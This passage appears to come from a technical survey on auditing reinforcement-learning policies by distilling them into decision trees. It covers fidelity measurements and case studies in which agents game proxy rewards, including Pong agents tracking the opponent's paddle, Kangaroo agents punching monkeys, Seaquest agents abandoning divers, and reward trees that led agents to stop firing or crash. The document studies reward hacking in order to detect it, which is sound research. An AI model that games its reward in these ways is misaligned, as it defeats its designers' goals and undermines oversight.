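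Finding good rules is also hard. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, which means it is at least as hard as those logic puzzles. Learning rules directly from data is NP-hard in many cases too, so the network is not the only source of difficulty. Practical methods avoid the problem by accepting rules that are good but not necessarily the best.

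Some shortcuts in rule-extraction methods can cause an audit to miss an exploit. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 81 methods and found that many search-based methods limit the number of conditions in each rule, or consider only combinations that occur in the data. A limit of four conditions would miss an exploit that needs five at once. Considering only combinations in the data would miss any exploit that does not occur there.

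### Questions that are easier to answer with a tree

A tree makes many questions about individual decisions much easier to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard several questions are to answer for decision trees, single units and whole networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. For example, a single unit might pick out a parcel for inspection if at least three of four conditions hold: a torn label, a crushed corner, loose tape and no earlier inspection. It would pick out a parcel that meets every condition except loose tape.

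| Question | Answer here | Tree | One unit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse the decision? | 1 | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do the torn label and crushed corner settle the decision? | No | Polynomial | Polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| How few of its inputs are enough to settle the decision? | 3 | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the 8 possible parcels with a torn label does the unit pick out? | 4 | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

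#P-complete problems are the counting versions of problems like the logic puzzle. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because they would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

For a tree, one pass from the leaves to the top answers the first question. A leaf with the opposite decision gets 0, and a leaf with the same decision gets infinity. Each test then gets either the number on the branch the parcel already follows or 1 plus the number on the other branch, whichever is smaller. The number at the top is the fewest changes needed.

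The third question is hard even for a tree, because the path to a leaf may include unnecessary tests. In the first cart's tree, the path to "reverse" includes a test that the position is not below 9 and then a test that it is above 11, although the second test is enough. In a large tree, finding the shortest complete reason can require searching through a huge number of combinations of tests.

These results support extracting a tree that a computer can analyze, but the answers about the tree hold for the network only where the two agree. Barceló and colleagues also point out that they studied the worst case, and a trained policy may be much easier to analyze than a network built to encode a puzzle. They do not claim that a person can understand a model just because a computer can answer questions about it quickly.

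The complexity results still allow approximate extraction. For any network, 10,000 independent random states are enough to estimate a tree's fidelity to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. Estimating very small shares is much harder. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can count the inputs for which a network outputs "yes" to within a chosen percentage of the true number, because such a method would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. If an exploit occurs in one input out of ten billion, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, even though the resulting estimate of zero is extremely close to the true share.

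Wurm also proves a limit that extra computing time cannot remove. No finite set of extracted rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical outputs unless those outputs are constant. Otherwise, one can always alter the network slightly in some small region without breaking any rule. This matters less for auditing a policy, because the auditor only needs to know which action has the highest output. A ReLU network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions with straight edges, so an oblique tree with enough leaves could reproduce every choice, though it might have far too many leaves for anyone to read.

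### Behaviour and aims

Even a tree that matched the network in every state would not show what the agent was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, faces the same problem, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

In the column of five squares, the best policy was to move down from every middle square to collect a reward of 1 at the bottom. Suppose the top square also has a reward. From s1, moving up would collect it immediately, while moving down leads to a discounted reward of 0.81. Moving down therefore remains optimal if the top square is worth anything up to 0.81. The rule "always move down" would be the same whether the top square was worth 0.8 or −1,000. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the rule, because every policy is then optimal.

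The same rule can also be a hack in one setting and correct in another. If a warehouse wanted to test its scanner by passing a label under it all day, the first cart's three rules would be correct. Rules can help calculate a policy's return under the proxy and under the true reward, but they don't specify the true reward.

This ambiguity is less serious for reward hacking than for goal misgeneralization, because the auditor usually has access to the proxy reward. If the first cart's rules deliver no parcels, the cart is hacking its reward if they earn a high proxy return and is probably incompetent if they earn a low one. The comparison works even when the proxy is a network trained on human ratings, since the auditor can compute the network's scores without understanding how it works.

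In goal misgeneralization, nobody has written down the wrong goal, so the auditor has no formula to test the rules against. A rule that sends the cart to whichever door the truck is parked at would show that the north door is not the cart's goal, but only if the auditor had seen how the network behaves when the truck parks elsewhere.

An auditor can identify some reward hacks without specifying a complete reward function. Knowing that parcels should end up on the truck is enough to identify the first cart's rules as a hack, but the auditor would need to know more to find fault with a cart that delivered every parcel and drove over glassware on the way.

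## Measurements of fidelity, size and scale

Trees copy networks closely on simple control tasks and much less well on simulated robots and video games. A tree can be too large to read, or earn much less return than the network it copies. It also needs a symbolic state, which many tasks do not supply. Researchers have often measured size and return, but have much less often reported how closely the tree agrees with the network, which matters most to an auditor.

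### A comparison of 40,000 extracted policies

Kohler and colleagues extracted roughly 40,000 policies across 16 tasks. About 35,000 are for classic control (small physics problems such as balancing a pole), another 5,000 are for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and 400 are for Atari games with symbolic states. The researchers used trained networks from a public collection as teachers and fitted 15 types of policy, including linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and tiny neural networks. They averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes and rescaled it so that random play scored 0 and the teacher scored 1.

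In classic control, the extracted policies almost always matched their teachers. On MuJoCo and Atari they fell short on average, even with the best method of collecting training data. These averages pool every type of policy, including trees with four nodes, so they understate what the best tree can do. Tiny networks did best in classic control, and trees did best on Atari.

For each task, the researchers also checked whether the best policy of each type passed the score they counted as solving it. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, and half-cheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, which has 180. Solving a task can be much easier than matching the teacher. The threshold for half-cheetah was 3,000, but Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured an average return of 8,898 for a network trained with the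 same algorithm.

### Running time and program size as stand-ins for readability

Kohler and colleagues estimated simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will do, using two proxies and without asking anyone to read the policies. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of tracing one decision, and the size of the program in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. These efforts can differ greatly for a tree. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, but each decision uses only six.

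Running times are comparable only if every policy is written in the same simple way. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library, but 79 microseconds as plain Python programs. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into Python code that performs one elementary operation at a time. A linear policy for driving out of the valley becomes three sums, one per action, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got similar scores whether they had few parameters or many.

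After unfolding, trees ran faster than networks, which fits earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But measured by program size, a small network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Program size is more relevant to an auditor, who has to read every branch because any of them might contain an exploit.

Both proxy measures miss a lot. A person takes longer to multiply a car's speed by 30.83 than to compare two numbers, while a processor does both about equally quickly. The measures also ignore what the features mean, so the fertilizer program that subtracts days from nitrogen would look about as simple as one that used the calendar directly.

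The number of features was the best predictor of how fast a good policy could run. In a statistical model of the results, it accounted for about 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for program size. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but they suggest that trees for tasks with many features will usually be harder to read.

### Return lost in conversion

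A tree may be small because it leaves out part of what made the network good. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* measures the resulting loss in performance on five control tasks. The researchers trained networks and then fitted trees with at most five or eight levels of tests. In the valley task, the trees lost no performance. In cart-pole, the deeper trees averaged 476 and the networks 500. The losses were far larger in Lunar Lander and pendulum. In Lunar Lander, the deeper trees averaged −150 and the networks 241. In pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod up and hold it there, the trees averaged −854 and the networks −191. Fitting the trees with VIPER instead made little difference in the three tasks where it could run.

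Converting soft trees into hard trees also reduced return. A soft tree combines several features in each test and follows every branch at once, giving each a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can train such a tree directly, but the tree is very difficult for a person to read, so the researchers converted it into a hard tree, which tests one feature at a time and follows only one branch after each test. The return fell from 500 to 128 in cart-pole and from −310 to −1,343 in pendulum.

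The paper summarizes the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average was 2.5 for the deeper trees, 3.1 for hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree from the start. SYMPOL's average understates its losses because a gain of 1.04 in the valley task cancels smaller losses in other tasks. SYMPOL involves no conversion, so its gains and losses must come from comparing two separate evaluations of the same policy. They are still much smaller than the losses of the converted trees in Lunar Lander and pendulum.

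A larger tree can avoid much of the loss. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and on eight of ten tasks their trees came close to the teacher or beat it. In Lunar Lander, the tree's average return was 233 and its teacher's was 149. The exceptions were half-cheetah, where the tree earned 5,023 to the teacher's 8,898, and Walker2d, where it earned 1,815 to the teacher's 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that these tasks need more leaves. The quality of the teacher also matters. The half-cheetah tree lost 44% of its teacher's return but still beat the VIPER experiment's teacher, which earned 4,189, although the two versions of the task may differ.

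Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the return has dropped only slightly and is still above a fixed minimum.
4. If the return is too low, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

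In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and earned a return of 236.5. The return fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves. Returns varied widely between episodes, so part of this recovery may be noise. The 32-leaf tree still kept 78% of the teacher's return, and a person could read it in one sitting.

This method suits building a compact controller, but it is risky for an audit. A rare exploit would sit in rarely visited nodes, which the method tries to remove first. If the exploit earned little, like the second cart's repeated scans, the return would barely change and the method would accept the cut. However, the method records every accepted cut, so an auditor could read the deleted branches along with the final tree.

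### Agreement with the teacher

A decision tree can earn more reward than its teacher while choosing different actions. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network had 219 possible actions, most of which change how lines connect inside a substation. They recorded its actions only in stressed states, where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and fitted a tree with 199 nodes to this data.

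The tree chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of the stressed test states and one of the teacher's top three in 99.9%. Over 100 new episodes, the tree earned 23% more reward than the teacher and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with the teacher's 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher had not finished learning and still acted partly at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state.

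The tree also relied on different inputs from the teacher. The researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much each policy's choices worsened. The teacher depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. This test can mislead when features are correlated, as they are here. Still, reading the tree to find out what the teacher responds to would probably give the wrong answer.

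The teacher used 149 different actions in the recorded states, but the 199-node tree has only 100 leaves, each with one action. The tree therefore leaves out at least 49 of the teacher's actions. Two actions made up much of the record, so the missing actions reduce fidelity only slightly.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. It had 190,628 nodes and matched the teacher in only 63.3% of states, but its average reward was within 0.1% of the single tree's. Average reward therefore doesn't reveal that one of these policies is much closer to the teacher than the other. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) found in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* that, in a pole-balancing task, a tree matched its teacher's perfect return but rapidly switched the direction of its push, while the teacher pushed smoothly.

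When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, exact matches are rare. *ORCAID* (2026) therefore measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the two policies' actions, and measures performance separately. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the copy reproduces. The teacher adjusts an offshore wind farm's output to reduce the charges for producing more or less than planned. A tree with three levels of tests had an R² of 0.45. The cost under the tree was 0.75 euros per megawatt in each 15-minute period, compared with 0.21 euros under the teacher and 3.22 euros with no control.

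Bruninx and colleagues got lower costs from a model that adds up one curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. When they gave profitable decisions more weight in training, the cost fell from 0.63 to 0.58 euros while R² stayed at 0.57. They had also removed effects that an expert could not justify to the grid operator. One such effect made the farm continue in the direction of its forecast error, whatever the grid needed, so a reader of the finished model would not see it.

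The 2026 study with the highest fidelity used very large trees. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted one tree for each of five drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of test states, but each had about 1,800 tests and as many leaves. Lowering the depth limit from 15 levels of tests to 10 reduced fidelity to 91.2%. Raising it from 15 to 20 more than doubled the trees' size and increased fidelity only to 98.3%.

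The table below lists results for single trees. A dash means the study does not report the figure. The wind farm's returns are its costs with a minus sign.

| Task | Study | Nodes | Fidelity | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | *Mitigating Information Loss* | 315 | – | 500 | 476 |
| Lunar Lander | *Mitigating Information Loss* | 270 | – | 241 | −150 |
| Pendulum | *Mitigating Information Loss* | 388 | – | −191 | −854 |
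| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 2,047 | – | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 2,047 | – | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 2,047 | – | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Wind farm | Bruninx and colleagues | up to 15 | R² 0.45 | −0.21 | −0.75 |
| Power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 199 | 78.3% | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Drones | Farooq and Iqbal | 3,600 each | 97.9% | – | – |

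Many of the papers don't report fidelity, shown by a dash in the table, which is a problem for auditors. Most of these researchers wanted a readable replacement for the network, so measuring return made sense. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes this focus and adds a term to the training objective that rewards agreement with the teacher. An earlier paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), reports that its trees matched a mountain-car policy in 81.3% of test cases, compared with 78.6% for ordinary CART trees, although the state in that task has only two features.

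### Where the disagreements fall

The worst-case calculation for rare exploits implies that an exploit could occur in 2% of the drones' states, or a fifth of the power grid's stressed states, without appearing in the trees.

Farooq and Iqbal, unusually, report where the disagreements occur. About 68% were in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and 7% were in states where another drone was within two squares. They use the low second figure to explain why the trees predict collisions well, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such states are. If they make up 7% of all states, the trees are no more reliable there than elsewhere, and if they make up 1%, the error rate there is seven times the average.

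Farooq and Iqbal also show how little an overall score can guarantee. If a tree and a network disagree in a share ε of states and an episode has H steps, the network's chance of an accident exceeds the tree's by at most

H × ε = 200 × 0.021 = 4.2.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. The networks themselves were therefore run for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% predicted from the trees. The prediction for finding all three targets was less accurate, at 43.8% compared with the 48.2% measured for the networks.

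Few studies report agreement on rare states or on states where a mistake does a lot of harm. The power-grid study comes closest by testing only stressed states, but it gives one figure for all of them. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) considers how much the copy's actions differ from the teacher's and uses the teacher's value function to estimate how much worse they are. That would identify harmful disagreements, although it measures harm by the reward that the teacher trained on.

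### What a symbolic state leaves out

All of these trees need named inputs. For Atari games, most researchers get them from *OCAtari*, a tool that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built to read objects from the game's memory. It lists each object's type, position, size and colour. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, so the team could work out what many of them mean. They had people and programs play each game while a simple colour-based detector tracked the objects on the screen, then looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered individual bytes to see what changed on the screen.

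In seven games, the tool scored 94% on average on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. Two methods that learn to find objects in images scored 31% and 77%. The warehouse cart has no game memory to read, so it would need methods like these two.

The list of objects also has gaps. In MsPacman, the memory doesn't contain the walls of the maze, so the tool can't list them. A tree built on this list can't contain a rule such as "if there is a wall to the north, do not go north", which LEGIBLE found in another version of Pac-Man. As long as the maze stays the same, a tree can still learn the walls indirectly, with rules such as "if x is between 40 and 48, do not go north". These rules might match the network perfectly, but a reader would have to compare them with a map to see that they describe walls.

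Seaquest has a more serious gap, because the agents' inputs omit the oxygen level. The player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. The memory-reading tool detects this bar, but Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents only on the positions of moving objects. INTERPRETER's trees also use the objects' coordinates. *Graying the black box* (2016) analyses a network that plays from the screen image, which includes the bar. This network moved the submarine towards the surface as oxygen ran low, and it had learned not to surface completely without a rescued diver on board.

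Suppose a network playing Seaquest keeps shooting when the submarine's oxygen tank is full but surfaces when it is almost empty, with the submarine and its enemies in the same positions. A tree that receives only positions must choose the same action in both cases, however many nodes it has. It may also use a substitute for the oxygen level, such as the submarine's depth, which would mislead the reader about the reason for surfacing. Kohler and colleagues link the failure of every policy in Seaquest to the game's many features, but if those policies also received only positions, the missing oxygen level could be part of the cause.

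An auditor can look for this kind of gap by searching the record for states with the same symbolic description but different teacher actions. Unless the teacher is acting at random, it must be responding to something the description omits. The search would find the oxygen bar but would miss the walls of a maze that never changes, or a lamp that always lights up when someone is near.

People can also mistakenly remove features that matter. The memory-reading tool has a setting that hides displays such as the score and the number of lives, which a good player shouldn't need. If a network had learned to react to the score display, a tree built with that setting could not show it. Delfosse and colleagues, in their work on agents with named concepts, let experts remove colours in Pong, where they are irrelevant, but note that colours in MsPacman distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

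Adding features can create the opposite problem, where a rule predicts behaviour well without describing what the policy responds to. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the drones' networks in only 78.2% of states when given the 14 numbers that each drone observes directly. Fifty hand-designed features, including distances and received messages, raised this to 97.9%. The trees' most common test uses the distance to the nearest target, but a drone can only sense targets within two squares. Beyond that range, the network could at most infer the distance from messages or memory, so a rule that uses it may not describe what the drone responds to.

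Learning to find objects from images would remove the need for a readable memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) tested this with agents that received either learned or exact object positions. In Pong, the agents could play about equally well with either. In Boxing, the learned positions were too inaccurate, and agents using them played poorly. Errors in finding objects carry over into every later step, so a strange action could come from a bad rule or a misplaced object.

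*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits trees to 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so it does not need to search for objects. The numbers have no names, so a reader can follow every test in a tree without learning what on the screen led to the action.

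## Cases in which reading the rules exposed a wrong strategy

In five studies, researchers read the rules of an agent or of its reward and found a problem. Several of the agents played Atari games, where a tool can name the objects on the screen. The researchers knew the tasks and had usually trained the agents themselves, so these cases show what reading the rules can reveal under favorable conditions.

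### Pong: following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and scores when the ball gets past the opponent on the left. Delfosse and colleagues built agents named SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which choose an action in three stages:

1. List the objects in recent frames, with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Calculate relations from a fixed menu, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
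3. Choose an action from these numbers.

A small neural network learns the last stage by reinforcement learning, and VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree. Every input to the tree has a name, so a reader can trace an action back to objects on the screen. The precomputed relations help trees more than networks, which can compute distances themselves. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores in six of nine games but clearly affected the networks in only one.

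Delfosse and colleagues followed the decision tree's path for one state in Pong. The chosen action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the tree made little use of the ball. They then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

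As with the cart's lamp, the path alone does not show which of the two cues the network depends on. The researchers therefore tested their agents in two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. In the other, it stands still after returning the ball.

The agents did no better than random play when the opponent was invisible. Networks that play from the screen image failed in the same way, although their average score in the normal game was 16.4 out of 21. Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had not revealed the problem because they show which objects affect a choice but not how. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

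The tree came from an object-based agent, so it is not evidence about the pixel networks. The claim that they share the fault depends on tests in the altered games. Hiding a paddle is an imperfect test because it also creates images unlike any in training, which could cause even a network that tracks the ball to fail. Keeping the opponent motionless is a better test because each frame still looks normal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that many policies fail in that version too.

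To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, about the same as the old agents' 17.2, and could also beat an invisible opponent. Agents trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also did not rely on the opponent, even though they could still see it.

The paper goes too far in calling the fault "previously unknown", because *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already stated that the Atari opponent tracks the ball at all times. Its researchers built their own version of Pong and trained agents against two kinds of opponent. Agents often won 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always tracked the ball. Their first agent could not get above 15 points after 10,000 rounds against an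 opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached. The researchers suspected that agents were using the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball.

Others had found related weaknesses without extracting rules. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps to argue that a strong Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) cites earlier work in which a small change to the opponent's play completely confused a standard agent. The tree's contribution was to identify one specific cue, which the researchers could then remove.

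### Editing one line of a Pong program

INTERPRETER, which turns trees into short Python programs, produced different rules for Pong. Only one of the six tests in its program uses the opponent's position. When the ball is on the opponent's side and the agent's paddle is not far above the ball, the program moves the paddle up or down according to the opponent's height. When the ball is on the agent's side, the program mostly compares the heights of the paddle and the ball.

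The researchers replaced the opponent's height in that condition with the ball's. The edited program played the normal game equally well and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still. This edit is a more precise test than hiding the paddle because it changes one quantity in one line and leaves the image unchanged. It also required no retraining.

However, the edit tests only the program, so it does not show whether the network used the opponent in those situations. The two Pong studies trained different networks, so one may have mostly followed the paddle and the other the ball. The trees may also differ because two inputs were almost identical and the choice between them during fitting was arbitrary.

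### Kangaroo: punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched, and illustrated this with a path through the decision tree.

The researchers corrected the agents' behavior by adding a reward for progress towards the joey. The agents received it for moving up, and for moving left on some floors and right on the others. The guided agents completed the level in every evaluation, while the unguided ones did not. The extra reward may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers also removed some of the agents' actions, including punching while moving sideways.

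According to the paper, punching earns more in total than climbing to the joey. Its own scores complicate this explanation.

| Player | Average score in Kangaroo |
|---|---|
| Random play | 52 |
| Pixel network | 790 |
| Unguided tree | 2,777 |
| Human | 3,035 |
| Guided tree | 4,050 |

The guided agents reached the joey and also scored more than the unguided ones. If these scores are ordinary game points, as the comparison with humans implies, the unguided agents were not maximizing their reward. They may have found the monkeys first and never learned that climbing could bring more points. A pixel network scored 13,297 on an older version of the game, so much higher scores are possible, but that figure does not show whether the points came from punching or climbing.

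*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a set of teaching exercises, separates these two explanations with a calculation. In one exercise, students raise the reward for falling into a pit to 5, and the agent then ends up in a pit in all ten training runs. The best policy under the same reward still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start, while a pit is worth about 4. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774, so an agent that ends up there at a lower reward has failed to explore, even though its behavior looks like reward hacking.

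The right fix depends on why the agent punches. If punching yields the most reward, the designer has to change the reward. If climbing yields more but the agent never discovered it, more varied experience might be enough. A tree shows the punching in both cases, so someone has to estimate how much reward climbing would have yielded.

The same study also created a clear reward hack by accident. In Skiing, the player should pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the player's distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them to collect it. This behavior is obvious from watching the agent play, even without a decision tree. The researchers corrected it by also rewarding speed.

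### Seaquest: leaving the divers behind

According to the Seaquest manual, the player should retrieve as many divers as possible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the game gives a reward for killing enemies but not for each diver saved. Both the network and the INTERPRETER program collected divers without taking them back to the surface.

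The printed program is consistent with this. Of its 13 original instructions that choose an action, 11 fire a weapon. Two of its tests mention a diver, but both compare the diver's height with a shark's. Other tests are hard to interpret, such as one that subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Readers can see that something is missing if they know the manual, but otherwise they could take the program for a reasonable way to fight sharks.

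The researchers added one instruction at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

This raised the share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. That is a large improvement for such a small change, although saving one diver is much easier than saving as many as possible.

Seaquest also combines a flawed reward with poor play. In tests by Delfosse and colleagues, a pixel network scored 837, while humans scored 20,182. An agent that rarely surfaces runs out of oxygen and can no longer shoot anything. Better play would therefore raise the proxy return and probably involve surfacing more often, even if the divers were worth nothing.

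The researchers could also find this fault without the tree. They ranked the features that mattered most to their programs and noticed that the goals of Seaquest and Kangaroo were not among them. They then watched the network and the program play, and saw both fighting sharks in Seaquest and monkeys in Kangaroo.

### DistShift: following the wall

DistShift is a small grid with some lava and a goal in the top right corner, both of which stay in the same place throughout training. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* uses it to test SYMPOL, the method that trains a tree directly. The tree takes a three-by-three patch of squares as input and achieved an average return of 0.939, close to a neural network's 0.951.

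The tree shows that the agent keeps an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall, and that it does not step into lava. It has no rule for getting around lava, and it does not head for the goal. Following the wall happens to lead to the goal in the training layout.

The researchers then placed the goal and the lava at random, and the agent got stuck. They trained a new tree on random layouts. It avoided walls and lava, and walked into the goal when it found it. Marton repeats the case and illustrates it with more random layouts.

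This is a good demonstration because the researchers suspected the fault from reading the rules and then confirmed it with a test. But DistShift was designed to expose this kind of failure, so they knew where to look. The test only required moving the goal, and neural networks failed it in the same way. This weakens the paper's argument that finding the fault in a neural network would have required external tools or complex tests.

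Because SYMPOL's tree is itself the agent, the case is not evidence that a tree extracted from a network would have shown the fault.

### Reading a reward before training

Sometimes the proxy reward is itself a trained model. People compare pairs of recorded episodes, and the model learns to give higher totals to the ones they prefer. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used a tree as the reward model, so that they could inspect it before training any agent on it. If the tree's total rewards for two episodes are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

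e^R₂ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training adjusts the tree until these predictions fit the recorded preferences. The tree is soft, so Kalra and Brown follow only its most likely path, which gives a reward that a person can trace.

The first experiment used cart-pole, where the true reward was 1 for each step in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. A program compared random episodes using this reward, and a tree with three tests learned from the comparisons. The tree depended mainly on the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position. In random play, the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track, so the data contained little information about the position limit.

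An agent trained on this reward earns a perfect score if the cart starts near the centre. Kalra and Brown also started it at the edge of its permitted range.

| Reward used for training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Reward tree | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The figures are average true returns. Agents trained on the reward tree learned to balance the pole but ran off the edge of the track. The neural reward model had the same fault, but it could not be seen by reading the weights. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because ordinary training runs look fine.

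Their Atari trees worked from screen images, so the tests didn't refer to named features. To interpret a test, the researchers sorted frames by how strongly it sent them to the left branch, then compared the highest-ranked frames with the lowest. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the tree gave higher rewards to frames with more bricks missing. The researchers found no sign that it responded to the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points.

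Missing bricks and successful hits occur together in normal play, so agents trained on this reward appeared to behave properly. If an episode began with half the wall already gone, the agent might collect reward without hitting anything.

In BeamRider, a shooting game, the tree gave a reward of 1 when a shot seemed about to hit an enemy ship and 0 when it had hit one. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys a ship and when the player loses a life, and the reward model seems to have associated every flash with a low reward. Because of this fault, agents trained on the tree moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Kalra and Brown had found the fault in the tree before training these agents.

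Agents trained on a neural reward model also stopped firing, but the researchers discovered that problem only after training. Reading the tree therefore saved a training run. A reader probably could not have predicted the exact result from the tree, since a reward for shots that are about to hit might equally have led to frequent shooting.

Agents trained on readable rewards scored lower on Atari. When each reward came from a single path, agents using the best trees averaged about 17 in Breakout and 64 in BeamRider, compared with 49 and 255 for those using the neural reward model. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. Using all the branches at once generally worked better, but it makes it impossible for a person to trace a reward to a few decisions.

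### Reward trees as a diagnosis

Kalra and Brown built on the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021), which uses trees that test named quantities such as distance or speed. In most of their cases, they noticed the bad behaviour first and then used the tree to explain it.

In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal at a random position. About 600 comparisons from 62 people were used to build a reward tree, and agents were trained on it. The car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The corridor rule came from the successful recordings, most of which showed the car driving straight ahead because it always started facing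 right.

Bewley and Lecue compared two episodes from late in training that both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward. In one, the car reached the goal, while in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. The total reward does not distinguish these episodes, but a breakdown of the reward by tree leaf does. An auditor could use the same breakdown for any reward that has separate parts.

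Their lunar lander experiment is an even clearer case of reward hacking. One person gave feedback while the agent was training, and the researchers froze the reward tree after 100 episodes. The agent did well under the frozen reward, but its score under the game's original reward gradually fell. The tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the lander descended fast and crashed. In a second attempt, the researchers spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training. The new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and the landings became softer.

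### Sorting the cases

The studies call most of these faults "misalignment". The table sorts them by the definitions of reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and shortcuts, and shows how someone could have found each one without reading rules.

| Case | What the agent did or the reward paid for | Type | How to find it without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Followed the opponent's paddle | Shortcut | Change how the opponent plays |
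| Kangaroo | Punched monkeys and left the joey | Reward hacking, possibly poor exploration | Watch a recording |
| Seaquest | Fought sharks and left the divers | Reward hacking, partly poor play | Watch a recording |
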